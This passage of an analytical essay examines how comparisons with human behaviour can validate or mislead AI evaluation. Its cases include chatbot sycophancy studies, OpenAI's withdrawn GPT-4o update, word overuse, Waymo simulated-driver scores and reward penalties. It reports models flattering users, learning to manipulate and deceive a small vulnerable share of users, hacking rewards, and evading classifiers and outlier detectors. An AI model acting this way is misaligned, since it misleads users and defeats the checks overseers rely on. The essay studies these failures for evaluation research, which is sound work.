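### What flattering answers did to users

A chatbot could endorse people more often than Reddit users do without harming anyone, so Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them wrong, then read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In the third, a live experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

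The table gives the difference between the flattering and the critical answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

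Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these two outcomes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Users rated the chatbots of Jaques and colleagues lower as the proxy reward rose, so asking them revealed the problem. A comparison with people is more useful here, because it can help detect a problem that user ratings would hide.

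Users may not have noticed the flattery. In the live chats, 7% of participants who talked to the flattering version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical version. A report from Stanford (2026) suggests that neutral-sounding language partly explains this, because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. For example, when one user had pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years, the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

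The experiments compare people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong. Without a neutral condition, they can't show how much of the difference comes from the flattery and how much from the criticism. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which either side might have had a point, but the critical version disapproved of the user regardless. Some of the people it made more willing to apologise may have had little to apologise for. The flattering version was more realistic, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as it did when given the same conversations.

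### Is 39% the right rate?

The human rate of 39% comes mostly from Reddit comments that other readers voted to the top. These readers had no stake in the dispute and may have enjoyed a blunt reply. A friend of the person asking would probably be gentler.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they are likely to be sycophantic too. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the main points in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. They chose third parties with no stake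 as their baseline because users often take chatbots to be neutral. Their results also held when paid online workers replaced Reddit's readers. They leave open whether comparing chatbots with friends' advice would narrow or widen the gap between chatbots and people.

The 51% for the Reddit disputes should be interpreted with more caution. People's rate on this set is 0% only because the researchers chose posts where the verdict went against the person asking, and individual readers don't always agree with the verdict. If one reader in five would have sided with the person asking, a fair baseline would be 20% and the gap would be 31 points. A chatbot that condemned everybody would also get a perfect score on this set. Adding posts with the opposite verdict would reveal that failure.

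Human advice can also be too harsh or too kind, so the experiments on making amends are better evidence about the true objective than the gap between chatbot and human advice. But the experiments only measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, and nobody followed up to see whether the relationships improved.

The gap also doesn't show that training on approval caused it. Chatbots might side with users because the example responses they learned from were polite, or because their instructions call for a supportive tone. Outside researchers could check this by testing each model before and after its training on preferences, but most developers of commercial chatbots don't release the earlier versions.

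### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published an account of problems with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI wrote in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model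 without the new signal, which would have been a more direct test.

The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

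OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions in the trial than to the testers' doubts. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. It was not an independent check, because the new reward signal was also built on thumbs-up ratings. The testers' impressions did provide an independent check, because nobody had trained the model to satisfy them.

Comparing the model's endorsement rate with people's might not have caught the update. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update, and it already endorsed users' actions 91% of the time, so the update could have raised the rate by at most nine percentage points. A comparison with people would have flagged the older version too, while a comparison with the older version would have treated 91% as normal. A statistic with more room to change, such as how often the model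 drops a correct answer when the user objects, might have been more useful.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will now block a release over such problems even when users react positively.

### Words that chatbots overuse

Word frequencies are easier to compare than advice because software can count words without anyone judging what a reply means. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) tracks 21 words that became much more common in scientific writing after chatbots became available. The frequencies below are per million words.

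| Word | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 |
| showcasing | 0.59 | 8.79 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 |
| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 |

Words also come into fashion for other reasons. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) adapts the method used to estimate excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, comparing how often each word appears with the frequency expected from earlier years. The method also finds excess vocabulary from long before ChatGPT, such as "mitogenome" in 2016, which came mostly from a single journal.

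A similar comparison can give a lower limit on how many writers used a chatbot. Suppose 2% of papers would contain a certain word if nobody used chatbots, and 7% do contain it. Chatbots then account for the word in at least 5% of papers. The true share of papers written with some help from a chatbot could be much higher, since chatbots don't use the word every time. Combining many words brings the limit closer to the true share. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) uses 379 marker words and concludes that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of this vocabulary by the end of 2025.

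If chatbots helped write many recent papers, those papers are no longer a clean sample of human writing. Comparing a chatbot with papers from 2025 would partly mean comparing it with other chatbots, so the divergence may be low even if the chatbot's vocabulary is far from what people would use unaided. Text from before 2022 avoids this problem but lacks newer topics, so a chatbot's use of the vocabulary for those topics could be mistaken for a fault.

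The size of the gap also depends on which human writing the chatbot is compared with. According to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, "delve" appeared in ChatGPT's writing nearly 20 times as often as in biomedical abstracts, but less than five times as often as in research preprints. The overused words also change from one model to the next. GPT-4o-mini, for example, no longer overused "boasts" but used "underscore" significantly more.

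### Separating preference training from other causes

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether training on preferences causes the overuse. They used Meta's Llama 3.2, which is available as both a base model and a finished assistant called Instruct.

1. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and cut each one in half.
2. Both versions of Llama continued the abstracts from the first half, which produced over two million words from each.
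3. A chi-squared test picked out words that Instruct used significantly more often than the base model.
4. They compared Instruct's frequencies with those in the real second halves, which people had written.

The third step found 814 words, and Instruct used 813 of them significantly more often than people did. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 per million words in the base model to 124.9 in Instruct, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The overuse of these words therefore seems to have arisen after the base model's training. The result doesn't show what share of all overused words arose then, because the search began with words that had increased between the two versions.

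The largest increases are also imprecise. A frequency of 0.6 per million means only about one occurrence in the base model's text, so the increase of over 8,000% for "nuanced" could easily have been half or double that. The laugh durations had the same empty-bin problem. Some words on the list, such as "radar" and "theanine" (a compound in tea), probably have nothing to do with preferences.

Instruct differs from the base model in other ways too, including training to follow instructions and to refuse unsafe requests. Juzek and Ward therefore tested directly whether people prefer the words. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many of the listed words it contained. They chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but had very different scores. They removed any version that contained "delve" or another well-known chatbot word,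 because readers might have recognised it.

The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded nearly half the participants for inattention or implausibly fast answers, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. This preference was statistically significant, but the versions in each pair also differed in other wording that might have affected the choice.

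A preference this slight can still have a large effect in training. Suppose that training finds the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$. The probability of a text $x$ is then

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $r(x)$ is its reward. In the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward between two texts is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. For a preference of 52.4%, this is $\log(0.524/0.476)\approx 0.096$. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred text by $e^{0.096/\lambda}$, which is 2.6 if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and about 120 if $\lambda$ is 0.02. With a light enough penalty, raters can produce heavy overuse of a word without being aware that they like it.

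There is fairly good evidence, at least for one small model, that preference training contributes to the overuse. It is less clear that the overuse is a fault, since the participants slightly preferred it. Juzek and Ward point out that the people who rate answers and the people who use chatbots may want different things. Users who are tired of "delve" might well have chosen the other version.

### A verbal habit traced to its reward

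Developers can look for a cause in data that outsiders don't have. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%.

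The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with the setting as without it.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Because the task was the same, this comparison is more direct evidence about the reward than a difference between chatbots and people could be.

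During training, creature words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy setting, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to behaviour carrying over from one setting to another. It adds that some of the model's own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, had become training examples for later models. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

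A comparison with human writing would presumably have shown that goblins were mentioned too often, but only if someone had counted the mentions. Software can compare counts for every word in the vocabulary, as Juzek and Ward did, but someone still has to read the results. When OpenAI looked for other creatures, it found that raccoons and pigeons were also overused but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

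### Faults that an average hides

The Nerdy setting's habit was harmless, but a much worse one could go unnoticed if it appeared in only a small share of a chatbot's conversations. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to such treatment. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

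To see what this does to a comparison with people, suppose that a chatbot endorses the actions of ordinary users 39% of the time, exactly as people do, and those of the vulnerable 2% every time. Its overall rate is

$$0.98\times 0.39+0.02\times 1\approx 0.402$$

or 1.2 percentage points above the human rate. The KL divergence from people is 0.94 among the vulnerable users and 0.0003 among all users together. In general, if a chatbot matches people except with a small share $\varepsilon$ of its users, the overall divergence is about

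$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\chi^2(P_{\mathrm{v}}\,\|\,Q)$$

where $P_{\mathrm{v}}$ is its behaviour with those users and $Q$ is people's behaviour. Halving the size of the group therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter, even though each member of the group is treated just as badly.

Reliably detecting a difference of 1.2 points would take about 25,000 replies from the chatbot and as many from people, over eight times as many human replies as Cheng and colleagues had. A developer who detected it would probably think it too small to matter, although 2% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI counted in April 2025 is 10 million people. As with the heavy-tailed proxy rewards of Kwa and colleagues, divergence can be low even when there is serious harm in a small share of conversations.

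A statistic that is rare in ordinary conversation would work better. If people encourage something dangerous in one reply in 1,000, and the chatbot does so in half of its replies to vulnerable users, its overall rate is about 11 in 1,000, or eleven times the human rate. That difference is easy to detect, but the developer has to know what kind of harm to count.

Counting users instead of replies requires less foresight. Suppose that each user gets ten replies that take a position. If the chatbot endorses an ordinary user 39% of the time, independently for each reply, about one ordinary user in 12,000 will get ten endorsements. Among a million users, about 80 ordinary users and all 20,000 vulnerable ones would get ten endorsements. Real replies to the same user are not independent, because some people only ask about things that anyone would endorse. The developer would have to read a sample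 of the conversations to tell these people from the ones the chatbot was manipulating.

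## Agents trained to resemble people

Training an agent to match people on a statistic makes that statistic weaker evidence about the rest of the agent's behaviour. The size of this effect depends on how closely the training matches the measurement. The best evidence comes from driving simulation, where researchers have trained simulated drivers with no human data, with a small amount of it, and directly on a human-likeness score.

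### How the Waymo challenge scores simulated drivers

Companies test self-driving software in simulated traffic, which is realistic only if the other road users behave like people. Replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because recorded drivers don't react to the software. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition that Waymo set up to encourage better simulations. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and a map, then simulates the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian. It does this 32 times per scene, because the same start can lead to different futures.

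People's behaviour in each scene is recorded only once, so there is no human distribution to compare with. The challenge instead measures how likely the human record is under the agent's distribution:

1. For each road user, the software measures a feature such as speed at all 80 time steps of all 32 simulated futures, which gives 2,560 values.
2. It sorts these values into bins and computes the share in each.
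3. At each time step, it looks up the share in the bin that contains the real person's value, then takes the geometric mean of these shares.
4. It averages the results over scenes and combines the features in a weighted average, the realism score.

Even an exact copy of the human record scores below 1. Suppose a driver spends four seconds at one speed and four at another, and the two speeds fall in different bins. Across 32 exact copies, each bin holds half of the values, so the likelihood is 0.5 at every step. In the original version of the challenge, replaying the human record scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit.

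Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the features and weights of the 2025 version.

| Group | Feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Interaction | Collision | 0.25 |
| Interaction | Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Interaction | Time to collision at current velocities | 0.10 |
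| Map | Leaving the road | 0.25 |
| Map | Distance to the edge of the road | 0.05 |
| Map | Running a red light | 0.05 |

The score is closely related to KL divergence. If $Q$ is the distribution of people's behaviour on some feature and $P$ is the agent's, the average log-likelihood of the human record is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log P(x)]=-H(Q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of people's behaviour, which the agent can't affect. This is the divergence of people from the agent, which is not very sensitive to an agent that occasionally does things people never do. If one simulated future in 1,000 is bizarre and the rest are unchanged, each likelihood falls by at most 0.1%, which takes less than 0.001 off a score of 0.79. The three-minute laugh was a fault of this kind.

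### Scores and revisions

On the original scale, random movement scored 0.155, continuing at a constant velocity scored 0.287, and the best learned entry scored 0.645. Scores on the 2025 version are higher, but the two scales aren't comparable. Pei and colleagues' model, SMART-R1, led the 2025 leaderboard with 0.7858 when they submitted it, ahead of the next-best entry at 0.7852. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855. There was no formal competition in 2026, but according to Waymo's *Challenges* page the leaderboards remain open.

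Waymo has revised the score several times, citing accuracy rather than gaming as the reason. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page notes that a December 2023 update corrected how the software detects collisions and cars leaving the road. The 2024 edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* reports that a March update smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, began treating vehicles as capsules instead of boxes, and recalibrated the bins. The 2025 edition adds red lights to the score and measures time to collision only for vehicles. Collisions and leaving the road originally each had twice the weight of any other feature, together making up 36% of the score, and they now make up half of it.

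Some entrants reduced collisions with methods that wouldn't be available in a real simulation. In 2023, one entry generated complete futures and threw away those with collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that this can also remove collisions that the self-driving car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is. The 2024 rules require entries to simulate traffic step by step, with each step depending on the ones before. Software can't verify this from the submitted trajectories, so Waymo checks the entrants' code and manuscripts by hand.

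### A driver without mistakes scores badly

Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, tested the score on artificial drivers whose quality she knew in advance. One copied the human record exactly, except that she set every indicator of a collision or of leaving the road to zero. It scored only 0.72 on 5,000 random scenes from the training data, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. (The ranking is approximate, because she used a version without the red-light feature.)

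The low score comes partly from errors in the recordings. In Cornelisse's sample, 4.2% of human trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. She thinks nearly all the collisions are labelling errors, because the recordings show ordinary driving. If a driver that makes no mistakes gets almost no credit for a feature whenever the recording contains the corresponding event, its score drops by roughly $0.25\times 0.042+0.25\times 0.163\approx 0.05$. An agent can recover this loss by reproducing the errors.

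In scenes without recorded collisions, she also added collisions to 32 exact copies of the human record. Adding one collision to each copy reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Putting all 32 collisions in a single copy barely changed the score, because it depends only on whether each future contains a collision. The score also doesn't account for timing, so a driver who brakes hard at the wrong moment can score as well as one who does so at the right moment.

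Scores on this challenge can therefore mislead, because an agent may score high despite differing from people, for example by colliding repeatedly, and may lose points for being safer than the recorded human behaviour.

### Self-play without human data

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars and learn from encountering one another. Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), used this method at very large scale without human data. It produced natural, cautious driving but needed nine individually tuned reward terms and randomised driving conditions.

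A later paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), shows how such rewards can fail. Its policies, trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, almost always turned from the correct lane and got through the test intersections without colliding. But they hacked their reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The last fault is easy to learn in self-play because all the cars have the same policy.

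*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler reward. A car received 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. After 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7% of test scenes. These scenes contained recorded human traffic, which didn't react to the car.

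Its realism score was only 0.680, on a nine-feature version of the metric whose scores aren't comparable with those on the 2025 leaderboard. The cars drove fast and went through narrow gaps. They mostly took the right route but at the wrong speed, since on average they were 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position but only 2.4 metres to one side.

Human driving had no influence on the reward, so nothing in training pushed the agent to match people on the features the score measures. The score is therefore an independent check here, and a high value would have been good evidence of human-like driving on those features. That evidence is weaker for a system like Gigaflow if its designers adjust the reward terms until the driving looks human, because they have then used a comparison with people to choose the reward, even though the agent has never seen human data.

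### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, added a penalty for departing from human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues later wrote that this made the agents more human-like and better at coordinating with recorded traffic, but that a slow simulator limited training to 200 scenes and 140 million steps. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large model of human driving as the reference. The 2026 study examined how little human data would be enough.

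The researchers first trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers. They then froze it and trained the self-play policy with the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\tau(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the imitation and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The average is over situations that the agent reaches, so the penalty still applies after it has departed from the recorded routes.

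The table compares the results with those of a fine-tuned version of SMART, a model trained on human driving. The fine-tuning was meant to correct for the model's accumulating errors. At-fault collisions are those that the agent caused in recorded traffic.

| Training | Human data | Realism score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
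| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |

The reward barely distinguished the two self-play policies. The one with the penalty completed 96.8% of scenes without a fault, against 96.7% for the one without, because it collided less but left the road more often. The comparison with people detected a large difference in the severity of their collisions, which the success rate did not show. In 10,000 scenes, the ordinary self-play policy had about 50 at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely. A policy with the penalty had about one.

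The increase in the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725 is weaker evidence of human-like driving than it would have been without the penalty. It is still some evidence, because the penalty compares actions one moment at a time, while the score measures what happens over eight seconds, and small differences in action can add up (as they did with insulin). The reduced severity of collisions is better evidence that the driving improved, because neither the penalty nor the realism score measures severity.

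SMART had the best realism score but caused more than twice as many collisions as the self-play policy with the penalty. Designers who chose a safe driver by realism score would have picked the wrong one. SMART might still be the better choice for simulating ordinary traffic, including its bad drivers.

The penalty's benefit is also limited, since the realism score didn't improve with more than 30 minutes of human data. Cornelisse and colleagues think this is due to the quality of the imitation. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that penalties of this kind keep an agent from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments, though, the agent caused fewer collisions with the penalty than without it.

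### Training on the score itself

Pei and colleagues trained their model on the realism score directly. They started with SMART, which predicts each road user's next short movement much as a language model predicts the next word. After supervised training on human driving, the model simulated whole scenes and received the realism score minus 0.77 as its reward, so the reward was positive only when a simulation scored above the model's usual level. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. They then gave the model a second round of supervised training.

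On the test set, the supervised model scored 0.7846 and SMART-R1 scored 0.7858. Multiplying the change in each feature by its weight attributes about 60% of the 0.0012 gain to leaving the road and another 14% to collisions, so about three-quarters of the gain came from two features that make up half of the score. The likelihoods of speed and of distance to the nearest road user fell very slightly.

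This could be a real improvement, since cars that stay on the road are more realistic in most scenes. But the score also rises if a simulated car leaves the road in a scene where a labelling error suggests that a person did. Telling these two causes apart would require corrected labels or someone to watch the scenes.

*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) also trained SMART on the realism score. Because the score applies to a whole group of simulated futures, each future was rewarded according to how much the group's score would fall without it. On the validation set, this raised the score from 0.7804 to 0.7830. Rewarding the model for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered it to 0.7786. This is compatible with Cornelisse's point that the score can penalise safe driving, though the safety reward may also have disturbed other aspects of the behaviour.

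(Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 on the test set, which looks higher than SMART-R1's score. They assumed a perfect result for red lights so that they could include older entries, and Pei and colleagues list an earlier version of the same system at 0.7844.)

Both groups also report the average distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated one, which isn't part of the realism score. In Ahmadi and colleagues' validation test, this distance rose from 1.302 to 1.315 metres even though the realism score improved. For SMART-R1, it fell from 1.307 to 1.289 metres on the test set. These changes are only a centimetre or two, and people could reasonably have taken other paths, so this is little evidence either way.

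There is no clear sign that either model has hacked the score, but they had little opportunity to, because both groups used KL penalties and the scores rose by less than 0.003. Pei and colleagues also tried three standard reinforcement learning methods, all of which lowered the score, from 0.7734 to between 0.7611 and 0.7701 on a small validation set. Stronger optimisation could have a different result.

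SMART-R1's score of 0.7858 still shows that it matches people fairly well on the ten features, since the score was measured on recordings it had not seen. But training on the score weakens the inference from those features to the rest of its driving. Most of the evidence for human-like driving comes from the supervised model, which had already reached 0.7846 without training on the score. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score a proxy for realism, and suggest that the small differences between leading entries may reflect faults in the score.

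### Penalties that agents learn to avoid

By 2017, well before these driving experiments, researchers had proposed penalising choices that people rarely make. Such a penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one Cornelisse and colleagues used. Suppose an agent does something with probability 0.01 that the imitation does with probability 0.000001. The divergence of the imitation from the agent is about 0.010, while the divergence of the agent from the imitation is about 0.082, eight times as much. The second therefore penalises rare behaviour more heavily, including useful behaviour such as an emergency swerve. It can also fail when the imitation predicts human behaviour inaccurately, as Cohen and colleagues showed with the silent teacher.

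A classifier that separates the agent's behaviour from people's can also provide a penalty, but a fixed classifier is a proxy too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022) studies agents that exploit faults in a learned reward. In an experiment described in an appendix, the agent also exploited a penalty from a fixed classifier.

For example, suppose a classifier was trained only on ordinary human laughs and the laughing robot's three-minute ones. It can separate them perfectly by treating any laugh over a minute as the robot's. An agent penalised by this classifier could learn to laugh for 50 seconds at a time. The classifier would rate every laugh as human, although no one in its training data laughed for even ten seconds.

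InfoRM, a type of reward model for chatbots, raises the same difficulty. It compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, $z$, that keeps mostly what is relevant to people's preferences. In 2025, Miao and colleagues reported that answers that had hacked the reward were outliers in these numbers. They measured how unusual an answer is by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

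where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for answers from the chatbot before reinforcement learning. The distance takes into account how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. The reference here is an earlier chatbot and not people, so the method can't detect faults that the earlier chatbot already had.

Miao and colleagues also used this distance as a penalty in training. The penalty may well reduce reward hacking, but the number of outliers is no longer an independent measure of how much hacking remains. A chatbot could learn to write answers that exploit the reward while their compressed versions look ordinary. Checking for this requires a measure that doesn't depend on InfoRM's representation, such as people's judgements of the answers.

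### Keeping some checks out of training

One remedy is to keep some behaviour statistics out of training. Waymo hides what people did next in its test scenes, so entrants can't memorise it, but they know every feature in the score and can train on all of them. A hidden test set shows whether an agent matches new recordings on those features, but not whether it matches people in other ways.

For driving, Cornelisse suggests measuring how people yield, negotiate, and decide whether a gap in traffic is large enough. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds behaviour statistics and rates of abnormal events for all moving road users, while the official score covers only a selected subset of them. If an agent trained on the official score also does well on such measures, that is further evidence that it drives like a person. If the official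 score rises while the other measures get worse, the agent has probably learned something specific to the score.

Holding statistics back from training means giving up information that could have improved the agent. The designers also have to find statistics that the training doesn't already control. Average speed is a poor choice if the agent has trained on the distribution of speeds, because an agent that matches the distribution will match the average too. Statistics less closely related to the training provide a more independent check, but they may be less relevant to whether the agent does its job well.

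Another remedy is to retrain the classifier as the agent changes, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for their occupancy penalties. In the laughing example, the next classifier would learn to recognise the 50-second laughs. The agent would then need to find another way to avoid the penalty, or laugh more like a person. Retraining takes more computation, and the changing penalty can make training unstable. When the classifier can no longer tell the agent from people, the designers know only that the agent has defeated that classifier. To test the result, they would have to train a new classifier, preferably of a different design, on human recordings held out from the earlier training. The laughter study had only ten actors, which leaves little data to hold out.

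The strictest option is a check that never contributes to the reward, such as a panel of people who watch the finished agent. It can still influence training through the designers. If they train 20 versions of an agent and release the one that does best on the check, they have selected for the check, and the winner's result will be partly luck. Suppose that all 20 are equally good and that each measured score has an independent error of 0.0003, about the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues report for the realism score. The best of the 20 would then appear about 0.0006 better than average, which is as large as SMART-R1's lead on the leaderboard. (Testing all versions on the same scenes would reduce this, since they would share some of the error.)

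Waymo limits entrants to three test submissions every 30 days, which slows this kind of selection. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could have the same problem now that a model must pass them before release. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, the tests will gradually become part of its training. Replacing the test questions helps only if the new ones can reveal other forms of flattery. Writing them and collecting new human answers for comparison also costs money.
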